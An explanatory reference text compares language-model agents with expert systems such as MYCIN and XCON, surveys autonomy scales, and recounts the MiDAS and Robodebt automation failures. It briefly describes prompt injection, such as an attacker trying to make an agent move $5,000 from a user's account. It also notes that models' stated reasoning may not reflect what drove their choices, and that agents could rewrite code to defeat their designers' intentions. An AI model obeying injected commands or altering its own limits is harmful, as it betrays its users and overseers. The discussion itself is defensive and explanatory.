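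Mitchell and colleagues reduce the arrangement to two short lines of code, which execute the next step for as long as the program should continue. They say that at this stage people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. A developer could instead run a model several times in a fixed order, for example to draft an essay, criticise the draft and revise it. The model would follow the same steps for every essay, though the wording would differ.

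The model retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent seems to remember its earlier steps because the software stores the text of those steps and puts it back in the prompt. The software can also keep notes for later tasks. Sumers and colleagues describe a system called Reflexion, which used a language model to review failed attempts and save lessons from them, such as the fact that there was no dishwasher in the kitchen.

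Things can go wrong at each stage of the loop. A model may request an outside program that does not exist or make up the result of a call. It may also repeat itself without getting anywhere. Lassiter and Bent give a measure for this, the loop rate, which is 1 minus the number of different actions or states divided by the total number of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and only 12 of them are different, the rate is:

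1 − 12/20 = 0.4

The number needs some care, since a coding agent that sensibly runs the same test after every change also raises its loop rate.

### The same cycle with written rules

XCON, which configured computer orders, also worked in a cycle, applying one written rule after another to a growing set of facts. Computer scientists call this kind of program a production system and its rules productions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave a small example in 1972, which Sumers and colleagues reproduce. It controls the heating of a house with four rules:

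- If the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees, stop.
- If it is below 32 degrees, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If it is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72 degrees and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

At 30 degrees with the furnace off, two of the rules apply, so the program needs a way to choose between them. Soar, a more elaborate system from the 1980s, uses further rules to choose. Some rules propose and rank possible actions, Soar picks the best, and other rules carry it out. If there is a tie or no valid action, Soar sets itself the subgoal of resolving the problem. It can also learn by writing new rules for itself.

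Sumers and colleagues suggest that a language model is a probabilistic production system. A production can turn a text X into X followed by Y. A language model does this too, but it assigns a probability to each of many possible continuations:

P(Yᵢ | X)

Here X is the prompt and each Yᵢ is one way to continue it. For example, after "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are plausible. The program then draws one continuation at random according to their probabilities. In an agent, the prompt takes the place of the facts that a rule would match, and the continuation contains the action.

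The parallel between production systems and language-model agents is useful, but the two differ in where their options come from. A production system chooses among actions that its rules already provide for. A language model generates its options as it goes, and developers usually have it produce one or a few candidates at each step. The developer still fixes some of this in advance by listing the outside programs that the agent can call, but a single entry on that list, such as "send an e-mail", covers every possible message. In simple settings, the developer can list every action and use the model only to rank them, as in SayCan, a robot system from 2022.

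In an unfamiliar case, a production system may have no rule to apply, which Soar treats as a problem to solve. A language model, however, always produces a next word. This means it can deal with a web page that no programmer anticipated, but also that it could give Steven Schwartz court decisions that did not exist. Because of the random draw, an agent may also take different steps at different times from the same prompt.

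### One prescription, done both ways

Suppose a patient with serious burns has a blood culture that has grown a gram-negative rod. In one hospital, a physician consults MYCIN. In another, an AI agent, invented for this comparison, can read patient records, look up the hospital's guidelines and submit orders to the pharmacy. The hospital has chosen to let the agent order drugs without approval.

| Step | MYCIN | AI agent |
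|---|---|---|
| Gathering the facts | The physician reads the laboratory report and types in the answers. MYCIN keeps each answer. | The agent opens the patient's record through tool calls. A log keeps each call and its result. |
| Working out the likely organisms | The inference engine applies rules that specialists wrote. The physician can see which rules it used. | The model draws on what it learned from text. The log contains any reasoning that it wrote. |
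| Choosing the drug | MYCIN uses a table of drug sensitivities from the local laboratory and a written procedure. Staff can check both. | The model combines learned knowledge with any guideline that the agent opened. The log identifies the guideline. |
| Ordering it | The physician writes the prescription and signs it. | The surrounding software submits the order that the model proposed. The log and the pharmacy both have a copy. |
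| Following up | The physician decides whether to consult MYCIN again. | The agent reads new laboratory results and may change the order. |

If both hospitals give the same wrong drug, their investigations will differ. Investigators at the first hospital may find that the physician typed in the wrong result, or that a rule left out an organism. At the second, they can confirm that the agent opened the patient's allergy page, but they can't tell from the log alone whether anything on it affected the choice.

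The agent's log is better than MYCIN's record for catching misread documents, provided it includes the originals. MYCIN received only what the physician typed, so investigators could not tell from its record whether the physician had misread the report.

The hospitals could also change who acts without changing where the knowledge comes from. The first hospital could connect MYCIN's output to the pharmacy, so that written rules prescribed drugs without anyone's approval. People could still inspect every inference, but perhaps only after the patient had taken the drug. The second hospital could block its agent's access to the ordering system, so that the agent could only advise, like MYCIN without the pharmacy connection.

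### What the written reasoning shows

MYCIN could explain a conclusion by showing the rules it had used. A language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them without assigning a meaning to any of them. One weight may contribute to answers about medicine, cookery and law, so an engineer could examine every weight without learning why the model made a particular choice.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts looks like a reply to MYCIN's WHY command, and it can help a reviewer find mistakes. Sumers and colleagues treat reasoning as an action because it adds text to the agent's working memory, where later calls can use it. If the log contains the sentence "the patient has no known allergies" but the record lists an allergy to penicillin, the reviewer has found a mistake that could well have caused the wrong order.

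MYCIN's explanation was a record of the rules it had applied. A language model, however, produces its reasoning as it does any other text, by continuing a prompt, so the reasons it states may not be the ones that determined its choice. It may leave out something that had a large influence, or give a plausible reason that had none.

A reviewer can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts of the case. For example, if the agent said it chose gentamicin because of the patient's burns, the reviewer can remove the burns from a copy of the record and run the agent again. If it still orders gentamicin but now gives another reason, the choice did not depend on the burns. The reviewer needs to repeat the test several times because the agent's output varies from run to run. This takes a lot of work when a record contains hundreds of facts that might matter in combination.

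Measures from 2026 help with parts of this problem. Lassiter and Bent describe a set of measures by Rabanser and colleagues, who run an agent on the same task several times and compare the kinds of steps it takes and their order. Another of their measures compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. If an agent claims to be 90 per cent sure on each of 100 tasks and completes 70, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and users have reason to discount its stated confidence. This comparison does not show whether the reasons an agent gives for a particular action were the real ones.

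A 2026 test by Chiappetta and Mahari, also in the survey, scores the coherence of a system's reasoning from 0 to 4. The score is useful, but coherence is weak evidence of what caused a decision, because a perfectly consistent explanation can still omit the deciding factor. Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, consider it an open question how close agents built on language models can get to genuine logical reasoning.

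For now, the model's written reasoning is best used as a source of leads to check against the log of tool calls. The surrounding software records that log, so it is more reliable than the model's account, as long as the agent cannot alter it.

### Where written rules survive

People still write many of the rules in an AI agent. The most visible are the instructions in the prompt, such as "never order a drug to which the patient is allergic". This reads like one of MYCIN's rules, but no inference engine applies it. The instruction changes how likely each continuation is, and the model may still produce a forbidden order.

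An agent's instructions are also in the same prompt as everything else it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a web page or message, hoping the model will act on them. In an example from Lassiter and Bent, an attacker tries to get an agent to move $5,000 out of its user's bank account. MYCIN was immune to this attack because it only accepted answers to its own questions.

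Permission lists are stricter, because ordinary software enforces them. If the hospital's list allows the agent to read records and draft orders but not to submit them, the software will refuse to submit an order whatever the model writes. Staff can read the list and know what it forbids. But the lists are coarse, so an agent with permission to send e-mail can still send an unwise message.

Developers can catch some of these cases by checking individual outputs. Before an order goes out, a program might compare the drug with the patient's allergies and the dose with a maximum. These checks are if-then rules like those in MYCIN's knowledge base, and they have the same limitation of catching only the errors that somebody thought of. Someone also has to keep them up to date, as DEC's staff did with XCON's rules.

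All of these limits work only if the agent can't change them. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent rewrite its own code is much riskier than letting it add to its stored facts, because the agent could introduce bugs or defeat its designers' intentions. Mitchell and colleagues similarly oppose building systems that can write and run their own code beyond the constraints set for them.

### How long a task an agent can complete

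The loop can in principle run for days, but errors add up. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time and no mistake could be repaired, an agent would complete a 50-step task only about 60 per cent of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes because the model receives the result of each step, so how far they get has to be measured.

The best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR timed experts on a range of tasks, tried the models on the same tasks, and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. When METR (2026)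 re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results changed somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It put the model's 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure mainly shows that the model had reached the upper end of the test.

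Sixteen hours is how long the task would take a human expert, not how long someone could safely leave an agent alone. The agent might need much more or much less time. It would also be expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length, which is far too often for prescriptions. The tasks come from software work and research, and AI abilities differ greatly between types of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore looked at other activities, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but much of that data was less robust. A hospital would have to test an agent on its own patients' records to learn how it performs there.

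## What autonomy means and how it is graded

METR's time horizon does not measure how much a person takes part in the work. A hospital could run the same agent with a physician approving every order or with no supervision. "Autonomy" might refer to the agent's ability, to the hospital's arrangements, or to something more demanding, such as having goals of one's own. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi began to distinguish these meanings in the 1990s.

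### Autonomy from whom, and in what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation. Calling a machine autonomous and stopping there is like saying that a town is "north" without saying north of what. A complete statement has this form:

x is autonomous from y with respect to z

Here x is the system, y is someone or something that might otherwise control it, and z is a goal, skill or resource. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, added that the relation can hold in one context but not in another.

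The agent that arranged a workshop for a small firm was autonomous from the firm's owner in choosing the venue, but dependent on the owner for money, because the owner had fixed the budget and could close the account. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) use "dependent" as the opposite of "autonomous". They also point out that belonging to an organisation can increase an agent's autonomy as well as reduce it. The firm's budget limited the agent, but the agent could not have paid a deposit without the firm's account.

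The y in the formula can be the physical environment. A system is autonomous from its environment when outside events alone do not determine what it does. A gust of wind can push both a falling leaf and a drone off course, but the drone corrects its flight because it has a destination. In Castelfranchi's account, such behaviour depends on the system's internal state and on something that has not yet happened, here the drone's arrival.

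The y can also be another agent, usually a person, and Castelfranchi calls this kind of independence social autonomy. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) includes a commentary in which Castelfranchi lists some of the things this autonomy can cover. A system might be autonomous in planning but lack permission to act. It might also have its own sources of information, which he calls autonomy in believing. The table applies these distinctions to two expert systems, a drone that an operator has given a destination, and a coding agent.

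| System | From its environment | From people, in getting information | From people, in choosing means | From people, in carrying out the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Works towards a fixed goal, but deals only with typed answers | None: the physician supplies the facts of the case | Some: selects its rules and questions | None: the physician prescribes |
| XCON | Little: responds to the contents of an order | None: receives the order from people | Some: adds and arranges parts by written rules | None: people build the computer |
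| Drone | Corrects for wind and obstacles | Has its own sensors | Chooses the route | Flies the route |
| Coding agent | Changes its plan when a test fails | Opens files and runs tests | Chooses most of its steps | Edits files, within its permissions |

MYCIN and XCON are graded as dependent mainly because of how people connected them to the world. Connecting MYCIN to the laboratory's computer would have changed its entry in the third column without changing any of its medical rules.

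Not everyone accepts that a program like the coding agent belongs in this table. Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, argued in the same collection that a seriously autonomous agent needs a body and that its interactions with its surroundings should change it over time. One of his examples is Ecobot, a robot that searches for insects and converts them into energy to recharge itself. By Castelfranchi's formula, Ecobot is autonomous from its keepers with respect to fuel, but we can't infer anything about its other abilities from that. Chella concedes that a body is not enough, since insects have excellent bodies and he doubts that they are autonomous. His standard may suit a robot on Mars, but it is of limited use for deciding which systems need watching, because a program with no body can still empty a bank account.

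### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

Executive autonomy is freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. All four systems in the table have at least a little. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own and adopts other people's goals only for its own reasons. None of the four systems has this kind of autonomy. For example, the drone's operator picks the destination, and the coding agent's user picks the program to repair.

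The coding agent sets its own goals in one sense. If a user asks it to stop a program from crashing, it may first aim to reproduce the crash. Castelfranchi's 2011 list of the sources of goals includes goals that an agent discovers by reasoning, but he classes these as instrumental, meaning they matter only as steps towards something else. A long chain of such steps can lead an agent to do things its user never had in mind without giving it motivational autonomy.

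Refusing a request does not establish motivational autonomy either. If a coding agent declines to write a virus because its developer trained it to decline, it is autonomous from its user with respect to that request, but not from its developer. The formula helps here because the question of whether the agent is autonomous has no good answer unless we specify from whom and with respect to what.

Omicini (2018), in the lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, follows Castelfranchi in concluding that executive autonomy is not enough for real autonomy. Franklin and Graesser would presumably disagree, since they count a goal built in by a designer as the agent's own. Engineers mostly side with Franklin and Graesser in practice. Omicini reproduces a definition from the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, a US military planning document for 2011 to 2036. It uses "automatic" only for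 a system that follows a path someone else has laid down and corrects small deviations, while an autonomous system chooses its behaviour to reach a goal that a human has set. In Castelfranchi's terms, such a system has only executive autonomy.

The roadmap also treats machine learning as optional, describing an autonomous system as one that can make decisions from a set of rules or limitations. By this definition, a drone that picks its route with hand-written rules is autonomous. A drone that holds a fixed course is automatic, even if it uses a learned program to do so.

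### The older scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their report gave engineers the best-known scale of automation. In the form in which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
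2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person.

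The biggest practical change is probably between levels 5 and 6. If the person doesn't respond because they are ill, busy or asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the computer acts anyway.

Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was working on a mechanical arm whose autonomy fell in the middle of the scale. To have it remove a nut from a bolt, an operator moved the arm to the nut, recorded the position, recorded a half-turn and saved the sequence. The arm then turned the nut and pulled. Resistance above a set force was taken to mean that the nut was still attached, and under a written rule the arm went back for another turn. The operator did not approve each turn, but could take over at any moment by pulling a control stick.

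A single scale is awkward for a system that automates only some parts of a job. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed grading four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. MYCIN, which is a 4 on the ten-level scale, scores low on acquiring information, high on analysis, fairly high on selection because it recommends a particular therapy, and zero on carrying out the treatment.

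Most people know graded autonomy from cars. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must still watch the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but someone must be ready to take over when it signals. At level 4 the car still drives itself only under certain conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over. At level 5 it can drive itself without those conditions.

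The important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the car takes over watching the road from the driver. The levels describe the role the design gives the driver, so if the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep, the car is still at level 2, although nobody is watching the road.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) adapt the idea to agents built on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that this is a choice, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, outside programs, computer and request the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

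At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work and opens the websites, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant who comments on the plan and suggests directions but may have no way to take control directly.

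At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent picks the sources and the data, and contacts the user only when it reaches a dead end or needs a password or a signature for an action on a list the user made in advance. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent may be able to use dozens of outside programs but still ask the user before each step, which gives it high agency and low autonomy. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent could, oddly, count as closely supervised when no human is involved.

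Their proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability, which their definition was supposed to leave out. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. If developers designed two agents to work alone and one was worse at the tasks, the weaker agent would receive a lower level of autonomy, although both designs give their users the same role. This would matter if regulators relied on such levels, for instance through the autonomy certificates that the three also propose.

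### One coding agent on several scales

Suppose the coding agent repairing the program that crashes on 29 February works on a copy of the files. It edits them and runs tests without asking, and it keeps a log. Someone at the firm monitors its progress. It needs the user's approval before it installs the repaired program for customers, and it asks for help if it gets stuck. The table includes the four-level scale from the US military roadmap, and the July 2026 scheme by Zheng and colleagues, which the next part explains.

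| Scale | What it grades | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | The person's part in a decision and its execution | 8 for edits, 5 for installation |
| Parasuraman and colleagues (four stages) | Automation of each stage | High at every stage until installation |
| SAE (0 to 5), by analogy | Who does the task, who watches and who must step in | 3 or 4 |
| US military (1 to 4) | How much a human directs or interrupts | 3 |
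| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | The user's role | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues (1 to 5, twice) | Capability and permission | Capability 4, permission 3 |

The same agent, with the same permissions, sounds close to fully independent at level 4 of 5 on Feng's scale and half-supervised at permission level 3 of 5 on Zheng's. Feng's level is high because the user seldom has to do anything, while Zheng's is moderate because people can reverse the edits and must approve the installation. If the firm let the agent edit the firm's only copy of a customer database without asking, Feng's level could stay at 4 because the user's role would hardly change, but Zheng's would rise because nobody could undo a mistake.

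The analogy with cars fails when the system can't continue. A car that stops driving on a motorway endangers people, so the difference between levels 3 and 4 depends heavily on whether it can bring itself to a safe halt. When a coding agent stops, the old program keeps running and nobody is worse off than before, so the agent could reach level 4 on this criterion just by stopping.

At the top level of each scale, a human still sets the task or the limits. The roadmap's "fully autonomous" vehicle receives its goals from humans, a level 5 car takes its passengers where they want to go, and Feng's level 5 agent writes the report that the user requested. The scales all measure executive autonomy or human involvement, so an agent could reach the highest level on every one of them and have no motivational autonomy.

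### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose to grade every system twice. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, and their comparison is with an employee who is quite able to do a job alone but still has to ask before doing it. Capability levels run from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission levels run from A1 to A5:

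- At A1 a person carries out the task and calls the agent for small parts of it.
- At A2 the agent advises and people act.
- At A3 the agent acts under supervision, and a person must approve its actions unless someone can reverse them or limit the damage.
- At A4 people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.
- At A5 people set general policies and the agent makes the decisions.

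A review begins with the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can be given. A C3 system, for example, can be given at most A3. The reviewers then consider how much harm the system could do, whether anyone could undo that harm and who would answer for it, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company should not use the system in that form.

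Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One looks for gaps in the data that sensors send from drilling sites and starts jobs to fill them. Each of its agents is at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose its cause and repair it, so the whole system is at C4. The company runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt downstream data. Staff can check its results against the original data and undo the repairs.

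The other system helps engineers review roughly 20,000 field reports each year. It could operate at A3, but the company restricts it to advice, at A2. If the system recommends equipment of the wrong size and a crew installs it deep in a well, nobody can reverse the decision.

The separation is sensible, and it lets a company tighten or loosen control without claiming that the software has changed. The evidence that it makes systems safer is weak, because the company's own staff chose and described both examples and left evaluation of the framework to future work.

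*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve aspects of a system from 1 to 3, including autonomy, reversibility and action authority, which is whether the system can only read and advise, can change content or can complete transactions. A single score of 3 puts the system in the highest risk class, even if the other eleven scores are low. A program that only gives advice could be in that class because it holds irreplaceable confidential data, so the risk class is a poor measure of autonomy, though perhaps a reasonable measure of risk.

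In Zheng's scheme, the capability level limits the permission level, so a C1 system may have permission level A1 at most. That is good advice, but it does not describe what organisations do. At least two governments have given a very simple program the power to make decisions about thousands of people.

### Do rules go with supervision?

Comparing expert systems with modern AI suggests that programs with written rules advise people and programs that learn act alone. If so, the boxes in this table for programs with written rules that act alone and for programs that learn and advise people should be empty.

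| | A person decides each case | The system acts without approval in each case |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules** | MYCIN | Thermostat, MiDAS, Robodebt |
| **Learned from data** | ChatGPT in 2022, programs that help radiologists read mammograms | The workshop agent |

None of them is, though there could still be a tendency. Language models can handle tasks that no one could have written rules for, so people have more reason to let them work alone. But written rules also appeal to anyone who wants to do without staff, because they are cheap to run, treat every case alike and look objective. MiDAS in Michigan and Robodebt in Australia are extreme examples. Neither was a full expert system, but both applied rules that people had written.

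### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Among other things, the program looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while earning money. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the program worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true because the case was at an early stage.

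One of the rules was a formula known as income spreading. MiDAS took the earnings that an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and divided them evenly among the weeks. Suppose that someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then truthfully claimed benefit. The formula gives:

$6,500 ÷ 13 = $500 a week

The person now seems to have earned $500 in each week of unemployment and to have concealed it.

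MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. The program entered a finding of fraud if no answer arrived within ten days or if the claimant gave certain answers. Those claimants had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

Michigan removed from the decision the agency's staff, who would otherwise have looked at the evidence before accusing anyone. The procedure resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system proceeds unless a person objects, except that the chance to object went to the accused instead of a trained operator. Many of the accused did not know they could object.

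The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to late summer 2015, when it stopped letting the program decide alone. According to figures it released in 2017, MiDAS had made 40,195 findings with no human involvement, and 85 per cent of them, about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong, still a very high error rate for a process involving people. The lower rate suggests that staff caught some errors, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

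In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

MiDAS's autonomy is hard to grade because the program made no real choices but needed little permission to act. A fixed procedure led from the data to the accusation, so it would count as automatic under the US military roadmap and rank near the bottom of Zheng's capability scale. Yet it had something close to A5 permission, since officials set the policy and the program decided the cases. In Castelfranchi's terms, MiDAS was autonomous from the agency's staff with respect to findings of fraud, but had almost no executive autonomy. The harm came from the lack of human approval, which would not show up on a scale that measures only how cleverly a system chooses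 its means.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used nearly the same arithmetic. People on certain benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

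For example, a person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and spend the other half on benefit with no earnings. The tax office's figure for the year is $26,000. The calculation divides this by 26 fortnights, so it assigns $1,000 of undeclared income to each fortnight in which the person earned nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described how government officers had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. When officials introduced the online system in 2016, they removed the investigating officer and shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips that were several years old.

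In November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, the government conceded that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

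An averaged income figure is weak evidence that a person misreported their income in a particular fortnight. One of MYCIN's experts would have given it a low certainty factor, and a physician would have seen the result before anyone acted on it. Robodebt treated the figure as proof unless the recipient could show otherwise.

Robodebt's central rule was also much easier to understand than MYCIN's rules or a language model, and simple arithmetic could have revealed its flaw. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, and the government kept raising debts from averaged income until 2019.

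## What it would be for an artificial agent to be socially independent

Acting without approval is evidently only part of what people mean when they call a machine independent. MiDAS accused thousands of people of fraud without anyone's approval, but it did so as part of the Michigan agency that ran it, and a claimant who objected was in dispute with the agency. The agent that arranged a workshop and bargained with a venue about lunch was closer to being a party in its own right.

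There is no standard definition of this wider kind of independence. The working definition that follows is this reference's own, and it builds on Castelfranchi's notion of autonomy from others. An artificial agent is socially independent to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It starts exchanges with people or other agents, instead of only answering them.
- It deals with third parties in its own name, so that they treat it as the party they are dealing with.
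- It persists over time, with accounts or resources that it can use again.
- It acts without a person approving each act.

In Castelfranchi's formula, a socially independent agent is autonomous from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, in its dealings with everyone else. A coding agent that spends a week repairing files alone may be highly autonomous, but it is not socially independent, because it deals with nobody.

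An agent can meet any three of these four conditions and fail the fourth. A help line that answers customers day and night under its own name never starts an exchange. An agent that signs every letter with its owner's name writes on the owner's behalf, as a secretary does. One that opens a temporary mailbox, buys a concert ticket and disappears does not persist. And an agent that has to show its owner each message before sending it still needs approval for every act.

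Persistence matters because people's willingness to deal with someone often depends on meeting them again. In *Agents without Agency*, which traces ideas of agency through AI research, Timaite and Castelle point out that Castelfranchi's 1994 account of autonomy already included an expectation of returning favours. A venue that gives an agent a discount this month can hope for more business later only if the agent still exists and the venue can recognise it.

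An agent can meet the definition without consciousness, legal personality or goals of its own. A travelling salesman meets all four conditions while selling someone else's goods on someone else's instructions. An artificial agent could likewise be socially independent with only executive autonomy, choosing the means but not the goal.

### What users supply without noticing

A system could meet all four conditions and still be hopeless at dealing with people. The sociologist Harry Collins gave a reason to expect this of expert systems. Collins (1992), in *Artificial Experts*, a book first published in 1990, argues that machines are limited because we cannot put into symbols what every community knows, but that we give them abilities by the way we fit them into our society. Taken apart, the argument runs roughly as follows:

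1. Expertise belongs to communities. People acquire it by living and working among others who have it.
2. Written rules capture only part of what a community knows.
3. The people who use a machine belong to the community, and they supply the missing part, usually without noticing.
4. The machine's apparent competence is therefore partly borrowed from its users.

A pocket calculator shows how easily people miss their own contribution. Someone who is 69 inches tall converts their height to centimetres by multiplying by 2.54 and gets 175.26. They write down 175, because a hundredth of a centimetre means nothing in a person's height. The calculator contains no rule for rounding heights, but the user would say that it converted their height.

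MYCIN's users contributed far more. For example, a physician had to recognise whether bacteria under a microscope lay in clumps or chains. The 1979 blinded test used prepared summaries, so it could not measure this contribution.

Human experts can borrow competence too. A specialist who gives advice over the telephone depends on what the doctor at the bedside chooses to report. But the specialist can usually tell when a report makes no sense and ask again, whereas MYCIN accepted a report that a man had undergone amniocentesis. If Collins is right, this ability comes from belonging to the same community as the caller, and a longer list of rules would only partly replace it.

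The argument matters for social independence because an independent agent has no user to make up for what it lacks. Third parties may do so instead. If the workshop agent ordered 300 lunches for 30 guests, the venue's manager would probably call to ask whether that was right. An agent can therefore seem competent on its own while relying on strangers who never agreed to check its work.

### What the builders left out

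The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did long periods of fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, found another source of the gaps. In her article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she wrote that these builders used the word "work" very selectively, and that when they described their own jobs, they systematically left out some of what they did.

Forsythe argued that the builders carried the same habit into their study of human experts. Suppose an engineer who does not count a corridor conversation as work interviews a doctor about how she makes a diagnosis. If neither of them mentions that she often asks a nurse how the patient slept, the finished program will leave out that question.

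Builders of expert systems said that a program given a case outside its knowledge would "fall off the knowledge cliff". They saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought the builders' unspoken assumptions were also to blame.

Her explanation is more hopeful than Collins's. He holds that nobody can write down everything a community knows, whereas she found that builders overlooked some things they might have been able to record. A team that both interviewed doctors and watched them work could presumably have closed some of the gaps.

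Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper among MIT's published course materials, objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. He argues that any format for representing knowledge commits its users to a view of what exists and how to reason about it, so the format biases the result whatever the engineer believes. MYCIN partly supports him, because its rule format could overstate the certainty of a conclusion even though the team knew about the problem. Fieldwork can show how such gaps arise, but not what share of the programs' failures came from engineers' habits rather than the formats they used.

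### Whether learning from text is enough

A language model learns from a community's texts, so nobody has to interview an expert to build one. Those texts contain much that no expert would think to dictate. They probably include enough descriptions of lunches for a model to avoid ordering 300 of them for 30 people, although no programmer wrote a rule about it. This weakens Collins's argument against expert systems, which relied on how little written rules can capture.

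*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the current dispute over tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot fully put into words. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. A system has it if its internal states stand for something, have a structure, and systematically cause related outputs. A simple example would be a single internal state that caused all of a model's correct plurals. Davies had denied that neural networks could meet this definition.

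Collins has not changed his mind. In 2018 he accepted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is good at recognising patterns from precedents, but he denied that it gives a machine social understanding. He and Simon Thorne extended the argument to language models in 2026. Scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly from what they have picked up in conversations within small, closed groups of specialists, which language models cannot access. Collins and Thorne attribute much of the models' obvious progress to people writing down and formalising more of what they used to say aloud, and conclude that the intelligence lies with the people.

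In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested some of this in physics. They told several language models that LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, had recorded a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the event, because the waves from such a massive system have too low a frequency.

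In a second exercise, the team uploaded ten papers on the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. The papers came from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. The team instructed the chatbot to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream papers. They did the same for gravitational waves. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to retrain the model.

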